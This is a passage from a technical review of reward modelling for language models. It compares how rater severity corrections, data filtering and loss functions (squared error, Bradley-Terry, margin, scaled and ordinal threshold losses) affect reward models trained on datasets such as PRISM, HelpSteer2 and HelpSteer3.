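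The correction can change anything that depends on the size of the scores, including squared error, whether a response passes a fixed threshold, and how far apart two responses appear. Raj reports that the average Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, although the median change was close to zero, and attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. But an offset cancels when the same person rates both responses in a pair, so slopes seem a more likely cause.

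Offsets should also have little effect on reinforcement learning for a single user. Adding ten points to the reward for every possible response doesn't change the best trade-off between reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Slopes matter because they change the size of the rewards relative to the penalty. In one of Raj's experiments, training on uncorrected rewards collapsed once the language model had drifted a certain distance, while training on PEBS-corrected rewards did not. Changing the penalty could have a similar effect to changing the slopes, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from fitting a separate slope for each user.

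A model that gives each response a single score, and each person a positive slope on that score, can't predict that two people will prefer different responses. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that gives each response several scores, called features, and gives each person a weight for each feature. Suppose the features for the beach-post summaries are feelings and facts, and the two summaries score (2, 1) and (1, 2). A rater with weights of 1 and 0.2 values them at 2.2 and 1.4, while a rater with weights of 0.2 and 1 values them at 1.4 and 2.2, so the two raters prefer different summaries. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights need fitting, so a few comparisons may be enough.

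### Raters and datasets for which it fails

PEBS improves on a single line shared by all raters once a new rater has given about five ratings. With around three ratings, PEBS does worse than the shared line, even after shrinkage. Fitting a separate line to each rater without shrinkage takes about 20 ratings per rater to match the shared line.

Although PEBS improved predictions on average, it made them worse for 28.1% of raters. Raters with few ratings and truly unusual habits are at particular risk, because shrinkage moves their estimates furthest toward the population average. Raj warns that if people from underrepresented groups supply fewer ratings, the method will pull their estimates more strongly toward the majority, and recommends checking for this before relying on extreme values.

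Demographic groups are a poor substitute for individual estimates. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency explained raters' offsets and slopes. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. A developer who knew each rater's demographics but not their identity could correct very little of the variation in how raters use the scale. The result also somewhat eases the earlier concern about topics, because if differences in the topics that demographic groups discuss had a large effect on average ratings, the groups' offsets should differ more than this.

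PEBS reduced the error on PRISM with all three reward models that Raj tried, but it failed badly with some models in an experiment on HelpSteer2. That dataset does not identify its raters, so Raj treated its five rating categories, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained only on coherence ratings, PEBS changed the error in predicting coherence as follows.

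| Base model | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | −42.15% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | −19.99% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | +109.76% |
| Llama-3-8B | +171.16% |

The Mistral result was too uncertain to count as an improvement. In the two failures, the reward model's coherence predictions fell within a narrow range, though Raj does not claim that this caused the problem. When Raj trained the same four models on verbosity instead, PEBS reduced each model's error on coherence by 42% to 43%. Because these tests involve categories rather than people, they are weak evidence of how often the method would fail with real raters. They do show that a correction can more than double the error, so developers should test it on held-out ratings before using it.

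The form of the ratings matters too. Raj gives a formula that uses a small pilot to forecast the improvement. Its inputs are the variance of offsets and slopes, the size of the random error and the number of ratings per person. The forecast was 8.43% for PRISM. For MultiPref, where raters choose between five ordered degrees of preference, the forecast was 17.96%, but the actual improvement was 0.47%. Raj attributes this gap to the formula's assumption of bell-shaped variation, which MultiPref's ordered categories do not satisfy.

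All of these tests measure how well PEBS predicts a known rater's next score. A developer who wants one reward model for people in general could instead use the estimated lines to convert every rating to a common scale before training. Raj's main results do not cover this use, and it has a problem that simpler corrections also have.

### Means, z-scores and percentile ranks

The simplest correction is to subtract each rater's mean from their ratings. A z-score also divides the result by the rater's standard deviation, which removes differences in spread. Percentile ranks replace each rating with its position among all the ratings that person gave.

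All three compare each rater only with themselves. In the invented example below, three raters use the scale identically but receive different responses. The first receives good responses, the second receives poor ones, and the third receives good ones of nearly equal quality.

| Rater | Ratings | Minus the rater's mean | Z-scores | Percentile ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70, 80, 90 | −10, 0, +10 | −1.2, 0, +1.2 | 17, 50, 83 |
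| Second | 30, 40, 50 | −10, 0, +10 | −1.2, 0, +1.2 | 17, 50, 83 |
| Third | 78, 80, 82 | −2, 0, +2 | −1.2, 0, +1.2 | 17, 50, 83 |

Subtracting each rater's mean removes the 40-point difference in quality between the first two sets of responses. A reward model trained on the centered scores would learn that the second rater's best response, scored 50, is better than the first rater's worst, scored 70. Z-scores and percentile ranks also stretch the third rater's four-point range to be as wide as the others' 20-point ranges.

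These methods work better when raters are assigned to items at random. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations, with three raters for every document. They simulated many smaller studies by sampling from the nearly 140,000 ratings, and measured how often a repeat study reproduced the direction of every significant difference between translation systems.

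Z-scores made the rankings more stable than raw scores did, but often only slightly when the same rater scored every system's translation of a document. The benefit was larger when different raters could score different systems' translations, since a lenient rater might then score more of one system's output. For English to German, assigning all translations of a document to one rater roughly doubled stability. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend that design but only weakly recommend z-scores. They also caution that a more stable ranking may be further from the true one. Their simulations assigned raters at random, so subtracting each rater's mean mostly removed differences in severity. PRISM's raters chose their own prompts, so subtracting their means could remove more of the real differences in quality.

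Percentile ranks suit ratings that bunch at one end of the scale, where a mean and standard deviation describe a rater's habits poorly. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used them in *ReasonEdit* to train a reward model that judges written critiques of edited images. Raters scored each critique from 1 to 5. A score's percentile is the share of that rater's scores below it plus half the share equal to it. A 5 is at the 70th percentile for a rater who gives 5s to 60% of critiques, and at the 95th for one who gives them to 10%. The researchers averaged each critique's percentiles across raters and converted the average to a position on a bell curve.

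They report that percentiles predicted a left-out rater slightly better than raw scores or z-scores did. Every rater in their study scored the same critiques, so a rater who gave many 5s was more generous than the others and had not seen better work. On PRISM, the same calculation would mark down scores in the 90s from people who had received many excellent answers. Like the Borda count, percentiles discard most information about the strength of a preference.

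Shrinkage limits the damage but does not prevent it. Suppose a developer uses shrunken offsets to correct the first two raters' scores, with a population offset of 60. With three ratings each, the weight is 0.39, so the correction removes 39% of the real 40-point gap and leaves about 25 points. With 50 ratings each and the same means, the weight is 0.91 and only 3.5 points remain. As more data of the same kind comes in, the correction attributes more of the gap to a difference in severity, although the raters are equally severe.

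The shared reward model cannot be used to settle the question either, because Raj trained it on comparisons within a conversation, which give no direct evidence about whether answers to one person's prompts are better than answers to another's. A developer could avoid much of the problem by asking everyone to rate a few common responses as well as their own conversations, then using only the common responses to estimate each person's offset.

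### Rescaling from written explanations

Another approach uses the reasons raters give for their scores. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, asked crowdworkers whether AI answers to questions about news articles were complete or missed minor, major or all relevant information. Five people judged each answer and explained their choices. GPT-4 then converted each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100, using a rubric that, for example, deducts 5 to 30 points for missing minor details. Two raters who choose different labels but describe the same omission can get similar scores.

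Three experts applied the same rubric to 145 judgments. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' mean score by an average of 8.1 points, compared with 12.9 points without the rubric. Assigning fixed values of 100, 70, 30 and 0 to the four labels gave an average difference of 10.1 points. Replacing each label with the mean of GPT-4's scores for that label lowered this to 8.4, so most of the improvement over the fixed values came from spacing the labels better. Using the individual explanations reduced the difference by only another 0.3 points. The rank correlation between raters hardly changed, from 0.33 before rescaling to 0.32 after.

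This method uses the same rubric for everyone, so it does not force raters who saw good responses and raters who saw poor ones to the same average. It can still erase differences that the rubric or the explanations leave out. Wadhwa and colleagues left every answer labeled complete at 100, so a rater who saw excellent answers and one who saw adequate answers would end up with identical scores if all the answers were complete. An explanation such as "better than the others" could also mislead, because it could describe an excellent answer among good ones or a poor answer among terrible ones. PRISM's raters wrote comments too, averaging 29 words, but about each conversation as a whole. GPT-4 could use them to judge whether someone was satisfied overall, but often not to explain why one response received a 71 and another a 78.

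## The same responses rated and compared in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2 has no rater identities, so a developer cannot correct its ratings for individual raters' severity or slope. But its raters both scored and compared the same responses, so developers can use it to test the loss functions directly. In 2024, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used it for what they call the first head-to-head comparison of squared error and Bradley-Terry loss on matched data.

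### Why earlier comparisons were unfair

Before HelpSteer2 included both ratings and comparisons of the same responses, the two kinds of data came from separate projects with different prompts, responses and raters. A developer choosing between a loss for ratings and a loss for comparisons could therefore only look at reward models that also differed in other ways.

Such differences can matter more than the loss. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), largely the same NVIDIA team, trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on two sets of ratings, with the same loss and settings. The model scored 66.1% on the RewardBench benchmark when trained on HelpSteer, an older dataset with one rater per response, and 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2.

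A developer could try to match the data by converting ratings into comparisons, with the higher-rated response as the winner. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that such pairs worked poorly for Bradley-Terry training. About 27% of HelpSteer2's pairs have equal helpfulness scores and therefore no winner, although raters often prefer one response when asked to choose. They also suspect that people apply different expectations when scoring a single response than when choosing between two. They therefore collected both ratings and comparisons.

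### How NVIDIA collected and filtered the ratings

Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. Each prompt had two responses from different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own language models. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored the responses for five attributes on a five-point scale, which the dataset records as 0 to 4. Each rater scored both responses to a prompt in turn, then said which was better and by how much.

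At least three people scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people scored it. NVIDIA then kept the three scores that were closest together and averaged them. If the helpfulness scores for either response in a pair still differed by more than 2 points, it dropped the pair, which removed about 10% of the data. Scale AI, which hired the raters, also removed judgments from people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. In total, about half of the judgments were left out of the dataset.

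The table shows the average scores and the agreement between raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa as in the summarization data.

| Attribute | Mean score | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.342 | 0.548 |

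Some of the improvement is probably real, because NVIDIA clarified its instructions along the way, for example on how to judge a response to an unclear prompt. But keeping only the closest three of five scores would raise the measured agreement even if the raters scored at random.

### What filtering does to dissent

Keeping the closest three scores can make a divisive response look unanimous. Suppose two raters give a response 4 for helpfulness and two others give it 1. If a fifth rater gives it a 4, the closest three scores are all 4s, and the reward model is trained on a 4. If the fifth gives it a 1, the model is trained on a 1. The fifth rater's score therefore moves the label by three points, while it would move the mean of all five scores only from 2.2 to 2.8.

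Removing raters who often disagree with others can remove careful raters along with careless ones, because a careful rater who is unusually strict or has different values also disagrees with the majority.

Wang and colleagues filtered the comparisons in much the same way. They coded each judgment from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), averaged the closest three and rounded the result. They dropped pairs whose closest three judgments differed by more than 2 points, and those whose average rounded to zero. If two raters find the first response slightly better and one finds the second slightly better, the average is −1/3, so the pair is dropped despite the two-to-one majority. But if three of five raters call the first response better and two call the second better, the closest three judgments are identical, and the pair stays in the data with the first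 response recorded as better.

Filtering left 7,118 pairs and raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878, so the training data contained little disagreement. The experiment therefore compares the losses on data where they should differ least, and provides little evidence about divided cases such as the 60/40 example.

In a later test, the researchers put back the discarded pairs with widely differing judgments, and their reward model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7% to 92.7%. It fell further, to 92.3%, when they also used every rater's judgment instead of the closest three. They conclude that a smaller, cleaner dataset works better. However, every RewardBench pair has one correct answer. Zhang and colleagues' model, which predicted smaller gaps after training on every rater's label, would not score higher there for being less certain about responses that divide people.

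### The matched experiment

RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and a reward model succeeds on a prompt if it scores the better one higher. The overall result is the model's average accuracy over four categories. The category closest to what HelpSteer2's raters did is Chat-Hard, where the model has to tell a great response from a good one. Wang and colleagues started every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

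| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on all five attributes | 92.4% | 85.5% | 95.1% |
| Squared error on helpfulness only | 93.0% | 84.2% | 95.8% |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 80.3% | 97.9% |
| Bradley-Terry with more weight on strong preferences | 92.7% | 83.5% | 96.0% |

Training with squared error scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Most of that lead disappeared when the Bradley-Terry loss also accounted for how strongly raters preferred a response. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the data and the loss don't matter very much, as long as training uses all the information in the judgments.

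The remaining gap of 0.3 points is too small to favor either method. On 2,985 tasks, a score near 93% has a standard error of about half a point, even if every task counts equally. The researchers tried three learning rates for each method, tested up to four saved versions of each model on RewardBench, and reported the best result. Choosing the best result this way raises all the scores a little and makes small differences between them less reliable.

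The training data also differed. The squared-error models could use all of HelpSteer2's roughly 20,300 training responses, while the filtered comparisons used for the Bradley-Terry models covered only about 13,500. The researchers trained on the ratings for two passes but on the comparisons for only one, because a second pass made the Bradley-Terry models overfit. These differences may have favored squared error, although they partly reflect a real drawback of comparisons, since pairs without a clear winner are hard to use.

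### Combining the two losses

Wang and colleagues got their best results by training a model first on helpfulness ratings with squared error, then on the comparisons with the weighted Bradley-Terry loss. The second stage raised its score from 93.0% to 93.7%.

New human judgments seem to have helped more than the change of loss. When the second stage used comparisons derived from the ratings, the score was 92.9%, no better than after the first stage. The order of the stages also mattered, as a model trained on comparisons first and ratings second scored 92.2%. The researchers attribute this to the difference in scale. A Bradley-Terry model's scores can run from about −35 to 5, while the ratings run from 0 to 4, so the second stage begins with very large errors.

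Collected comparisons also worked better than converted ratings for training a language model by direct preference optimization. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct initially scored 38.1 on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of helpfulness. Training on the collected comparisons raised its score to 40.4, while training on the converted ratings lowered it to 32.6. On Arena Hard, a harder test, the score fell from 55.7 to 52.8 with the collected comparisons and to 47.7 with the converted ratings.

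A final adjustment brought the combined reward model to 94.1%. It moved the model's parameters further in the direction they had changed during the second stage, and the researchers tried nearly thirty settings for how far to move them. On October 1, 2024, the model ranked first among more than 140 models on RewardBench, 0.3 points ahead of the next best. Two years later, the ranking still shows what this training method achieved, but it is no longer a guide to the best reward models available.

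The runner-up, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 91.4% on Chat-Hard, against the top model's 85.7%. The two models were within about 2 points of each other on the parts where people had decided which response was better. Where GPT-4 had decided, Skywork's model led by 11 to 19 points, possibly because its training data included GPT-4's judgments. A reward model's rank can depend on who judged the responses, even on a benchmark with one correct answer per pair.

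### Ratings and comparisons from different people

HelpSteer2's ratings and comparisons largely agree. Raters' graded preferences correlate with the differences in helpfulness scores at 0.90. The agreement may be partly because the same people scored both responses just before comparing them and wanted their answers to be consistent.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons separately and found much less agreement between them. They used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen online workers rated the responses individually from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the responses in each pair and could call them equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three of them. They counted the response with the higher rating as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. The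 table gives the share of pairs with each combination of rating and comparison results.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs and different results for 59.4%, hence the paper's claim that the two forms of feedback disagree about 60% of the time. That figure depends heavily on counting it as a disagreement when one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which happened in 45% of all pairs. The two methods chose opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. When both chose a winner, they chose the same one 66% of the time.

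Agreement is still low, since these totals would produce about 33% matching results by chance. But the ratings and comparisons came from different people, who would have disagreed somewhat even if they had all used the same method. Bansal and colleagues measured this by checking a fourth person's comparison against the majority of the other three. Agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Under the same scoring, agreement between the ratings and comparisons in the table is 63%.

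The two figures are not strictly comparable, because three people's combined judgment should be less noisy than one person's. But they suggest that switching from ratings to comparisons adds much less disagreement than 59.4% implies.

However, the choice between rating and comparing probably has some effect of its own. GPT-3.5 both rated and compared the responses in 42,000 pairs, and its ratings and comparisons disagreed 58% of the time. Differences between people cannot explain this disagreement. Ties again account for most of it, and GPT-3.5 chose opposite winners in only 9% of pairs. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed 50% of the time.

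Bansal and colleagues also had people rate both responses side by side. These ratings disagreed with the ratings of individual responses on 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing the other response may therefore matter as much as whether people rate or choose. If so, HelpSteer2's ratings are partly comparisons, because each rater scored both responses one after the other.

### Why the judgments differed

Bansal and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that disagreements arise mostly between responses of similar quality. Among pairs where the ratings implied a winner, the average gap between ratings was largest when annotators picked the same winner in the comparison. The second is that most responses received high ratings, with about 80% scoring above 4, which left little room to separate them.

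The other explanation is that people notice different qualities when they see two responses together. In one example, the people comparing responses preferred the second for its density and found the first dull. Those who rated the responses individually marked the second down for the same density and for not following the instructions, and gave the first an average score. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people rate dense responses higher but favor accuracy in comparisons. This evidence comes from a few written explanations, so it is unclear which qualities people generally favor under each method.

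Using more raters per pair would help if ratings and comparisons disagree because of close calls, but not if they measure different things. In that case, a developer has to decide which one better reflects what users want.

### How the evaluation affects the winner

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, excluding ties. They used squared error for the ratings and Bradley-Terry loss for the comparisons. Alpaca then generated 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. People judged the selected responses against those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Some compared the two responses directly, while others rated each one individually, and the response with the higher rating won.

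| How responses were chosen | Gain in win rate, judged by comparisons | Gain in win rate, judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on ratings | +5.3 points | +5.0 points |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | +11.2 points | +4.3 points |

The gains are relative to a randomly chosen Alpaca response. The model trained on comparisons was clearly ahead when people compared responses, and the model trained on ratings was slightly ahead when people rated them. Bansal and colleagues conclude that models do better when they are evaluated with the same kind of judgment they were trained on.

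The evidence for a full reversal is weak. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so a lead of 0.7 points under ratings could easily be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that training on comparisons lost its advantage when people judged by ratings. The training labels also came from GPT-3.5, so the experiment does not show how reward models trained on human ratings would differ from those trained on human comparisons.

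RewardBench tests models only on pairs, which could favor Bradley-Terry training in the HelpSteer2 experiment. Squared-error training matched it anyway, so squared error may have a small advantage that RewardBench does not measure.

### Whether order is enough

RewardBench also ignores the size of the scores. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs only to put responses in the right order. If r is the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one, they require that

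$$\bigl(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\bigr)\bigl(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\bigr)>0$$

for any two responses with different true rewards, including responses to different prompts. The learned scores can then stretch or compress the true rewards in any way that keeps their order.

Bradley-Terry training is harder because the model must also predict how often people will prefer one response to another. Sun and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison from that response alone. With enough randomly chosen pairs, the classifier estimates a response's chance of beating a random opponent, which is its Borda count.

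They also prove that a model that agrees with raters' choices often enough will usually rank responses in their true order. The proof assumes that a single true order exists and that raters are right at least half the time, and more often when the gap in quality is larger. In the 60/40 example, matching the raters' choices puts A first, but average utility puts B first, so the advice to preserve order doesn't specify which of these orders to use.

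An agreed ranking of responses is enough for rejection sampling and for Bansal and colleagues' procedure of picking the best of 64 responses. But a developer who keeps every response scoring at least 3 out of 4 needs scores on the rating scale. Wang and colleagues recommend training with squared error for this kind of filtering. Their best Bradley-Terry model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

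Reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Wang and colleagues used the REINFORCE algorithm, generating four responses to each prompt and comparing each one's reward with the average of the other three. Training makes a response more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. The invented example below shows two reward models that rank four responses identically.

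| Response | Score from first model | Difference | Score from second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | −1 | +2.0 | −1 | +10.7 |
| Second | −2 | +0.7 | −2 | +9.3 |
| Third | −3 | −0.7 | −3 | +8.0 |
| Worst | −4 | −2.0 | −30 | −28.0 |

Training with the first model discourages the third response, while training with the second encourages it almost as strongly as the best one. The arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry model cancels out here, but one very low score makes the other three responses look equally good. A squared-error model trained on ratings from 0 to 4 is less likely to produce such an extreme score.

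The gaps between scores affect the final model as well as the individual training steps. When training penalizes drift from the starting model, the ideal model's probabilities are the original ones multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to 1, where $r$ is a response's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If three responses start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead the model to give the best response 67% of the time. Raising the middle score to 1.9 reduces that to 49%.

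Sun and colleagues give two examples where the order of the scores is enough. One is choosing among sampled responses, and the other is contextual bandits, in which a system makes one choice at a time and receives a reward for it. Their argument holds when the system picks the option with the highest score, but not for reinforcement learning with a penalty.

Wang and colleagues' experiments do not show how much the gaps between scores matter in practice. They used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train one language model with their reward model that scored 94.1% and another with the older squared-error model that scored 88.8%. The first language model reached 58.6 on Arena Hard and the second 49.3. But the two reward models also differed in their data, their base model and how often they ordered responses correctly. A fair test would keep the order of the responses fixed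 and change only the gaps.

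## Degrees of preference in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

Reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores, so a developer may want raters to say how large those gaps should be. HelpSteer2's raters compare two responses on a scale from −3 to 3, where 1 means "slightly better", 2 means "better" and 3 means "much better". Negative scores mean the first response is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scale for a larger NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 pairs. More than 6,400 raters judged answers to general, scientific and coding questions, and to prompts in 13 languages other than English.

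HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 both label each pair with the rounded average of its three closest judgments, so the label can be one that no rater chose. If two raters say "slightly better" (1) and a third says "much better" (3), the average of 5/3 rounds to 2, which means "better". In HelpSteer2, 22% of pairs have a label of 0, although raters could not choose a tie. Because NVIDIA's filter removed wider disagreements, each 0 comes from raters who all chose "slightly better" but disagreed about which response was better.

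### One pair under four losses

Let d be the second response's score minus the first's, and suppose a rater prefers the second response by a degree m of 1, 2 or 3. A developer who discards the degree uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(d). Meta introduced a margin loss for its Llama 2 models, and Wang and colleagues call their weighted loss from the previous section the scaled loss:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(d-m),\qquad L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(d).$$

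Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat the labels as ordered categories instead. Six thresholds, from $\zeta_{-3}$ up to $\zeta_{3}$ with no $\zeta_0$, divide the possible score differences into seven segments, one for each label. The probability of a positive label k, and the loss, are

$$P(k)=\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-d)-\sigma(\zeta_k-d),\qquad L_{\text{ordinal}}=-\log P(k),$$

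where $\zeta_4$ is infinite. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model.

The table shows the four losses for a pair with a score difference of 1, using invented thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5. The pull is how strongly training on the label raises the difference.

| Treatment of the degree | Loss, label +1 | Loss, label +3 | Pull, label +1 | Pull, label +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
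| Discard it | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Require a margin | 0.69 | 2.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Multiply the loss | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Learn thresholds | 1.41 | 1.70 | 0 | 0.82 |

With the threshold loss, a "slightly better" label does not move the scores when their difference is 1, because 1 is in the middle of the label's segment. At a difference of 2, it pulls the scores together with a strength of 0.44. The other three losses always fall as the difference grows, so even a "slightly better" label keeps pushing the scores apart.

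Margins and weights also fix the distances between labels in advance. Margins of 1, 2 and 3 make the step from "slightly better" to "better" as wide as the step from "better" to "much better". The scaled loss gives one "much better" pair the weight of three "slightly better" pairs, which Wang and colleagues compare to sampling strongly preferred pairs more often. A model with thresholds learns these distances from the data. If raters rarely said "much better", training might move the top threshold from 2.5 to 4. The probability of a +3 at a score difference of 1 would then fall from 18% to 5%, and the loss on that label would rise to 3.05.

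The choice can also change which response gets the higher reward. In the 60/40 example, suppose the majority says that A is slightly better and the minority says that B is much better. Discarding the degree puts A ahead by 0.41, and the margin loss puts it ahead by 0.40. The scaled loss puts B ahead by 0.69, because the minority's weight is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the majority's is 0.6. The invented thresholds also put B ahead, by 0.43. The margin loss still favors A because no label's pull can exceed 1, however large its margin.

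In NVIDIA's matched experiment, the margin loss did no better on RewardBench than the ordinary loss and scored 1.2 points below the scaled loss. When training started from a model already trained with squared-error loss, the margin loss scored 93.0%, 0.3 points above the ordinary loss.

### Degrees as probabilities, and ties

A developer can also read the degree as a statement about how many people would agree. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give each label a value Z between 0 and 1 and use the loss

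$$-Z\log\sigma(d)-(1-Z)\log\sigma(-d).$$

One proposal is to tell raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Z, the share who would prefer it, is then 0.75, and the loss is lowest at a score difference of log 3, or about 1.1. For a tie, Z is 0.5 and the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Ties therefore affect training under this loss, whereas the scaled loss labels them 0 and gives them no weight.

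The theory assumes that the labels for a pair average out to the share of people who prefer the second response. If 80% prefer it, for example, raters could call a tie (scored 0.5) 40% of the time and pick the second response (scored 1) 60% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Liu and colleagues prove that any labels that meet this condition give the same expected loss, so with unlimited data the extra categories would make no difference.

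With limited data, finer labels help because they vary less around the true share. In the example, the variance is 0.16 with only wins and losses and 0.06 with ties allowed. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels can reduce, and never increase, the model's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily it can fit random noise. In their experiments, finer labels gave more accurate reward models. Including a certain proportion of ties also helped when the number of training pairs was fixed.

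The assumption fails if raters use "slightly" to describe the size of a difference. Nearly everyone might prefer a response with one spelling mistake corrected, but call it only slightly better. Training with a Z of 0.75 would then teach the model that a quarter of people prefer the response with the mistake. Stating the percentage in the instructions could prevent this, but raters would have to guess other people's opinions.

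Some developers take the opposite approach and remove weak preferences. According to Liu and colleagues, the Llama 3 team collected four degrees of preference, treated the top two as the same and discarded pairs with the other two. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this approach in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained an initial reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and decided which pairs to keep based on the difference between the model's scores for the two responses. In a sample of 512 pairs, GPT-4's judgments matched the original labels for less than half of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest differences, and for 83% of those in the fifth with the largest.

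These results may be compatible. HH-RLHF's labels record only which response won, so a slight preference looks the same as a strong one, which may mislead the reward model. Keeping a close pair in the training data is less risky if its label marks it as close.

### Learned thresholds compared with fixed numbers

Afsharrad and colleagues tested thresholds on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Mistral and Zephyr. They used two versions of the ordinal loss. The symmetric version requires $\zeta_{-k}=-\zeta_k$, so it learns three thresholds, while the asymmetric version learns all six separately. A third method, the all-threshold loss, adds a penalty for each threshold where the score difference falls on the wrong side. The baselines were the margin loss, the scaled loss and soft labels, which use Liu and colleagues' loss with probabilities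 chosen by hand.

The researchers evaluated every model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark in which models also choose the better of two responses. The averages below give equal weight to each of the twelve combinations of dataset, model and benchmark.

| Method | Average accuracy | Combinations where it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric thresholds | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled loss | 69.4% | 2 |
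| Margin loss | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold loss | 68.0% | 1 |
| Asymmetric thresholds | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft labels | 66.8% | 1 |

Symmetric thresholds did best overall, but the other two methods that learned thresholds did worse than the margin and scaled losses. The 1.7-point lead of symmetric thresholds over the scaled loss is uncertain because the researchers used a single random seed. In a separate test, they moved a growing share of the training labels by one level. The RewardBench score was 84.3% with none moved, 80.8% with three-quarters moved and 84.6% with all moved. Since moving more labels should not improve the model, chance alone may shift results by several points.

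Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the ordinal method makes less severe mistakes. When a model trained with ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.83 points higher on average, compared with 0.50 points for a model trained with symmetric thresholds. But the two models' scores are on different scales. The ordinal method includes a penalty that keeps thresholds, and therefore scores, small, while doubling all of a Bradley-Terry model's scores would double the size of its average mistake without changing any ranking. The number of mistakes, which is easier to compare, was 433 with Bradley-Terry loss and 282 with symmetric thresholds.

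Thresholds also let a reward model predict the degree of preference. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers fitted thresholds to already trained baseline models, the best came within one level 48.7% of the time. They conclude that the thresholds need to be learned during training.

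That conclusion seems too strong, because always predicting 0 would come within one level about 55% of the time if the held-out labels are distributed like those in the full dataset. The baselines did worse than this constant guess, probably because their thresholds were fitted to pairs the models had trained on. For the scaled loss, accuracy within one level dropped from 69.3% on the training pairs to 37.1% on the held-out pairs. Fitting the thresholds on separate data might close much of the gap.

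### What the thresholds reveal about the scale

Symmetric thresholds beat asymmetric ones in ten of the twelve combinations, which Afsharrad and colleagues take as evidence that human preferences are symmetric. In these datasets, +3 and −3 differ only in whether the preferred response came first or second, so symmetry means that raters used the degrees the same way for both positions. In HelpSteer2, raters preferred the second response slightly more often (41.6% of pairs) than the first (36.5%). Wang and colleagues could not tell whether raters favored the response they read last or whether stronger models had written more of the second responses.

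The thresholds near 0 settled earlier in training than the outer ones. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that the model learns to separate moderate degrees of preference before extreme ones. They do not analyze what the spacing between thresholds implies about the distance between "slightly better" and "much better", and it would be hard to interpret because it depends partly on the penalty.

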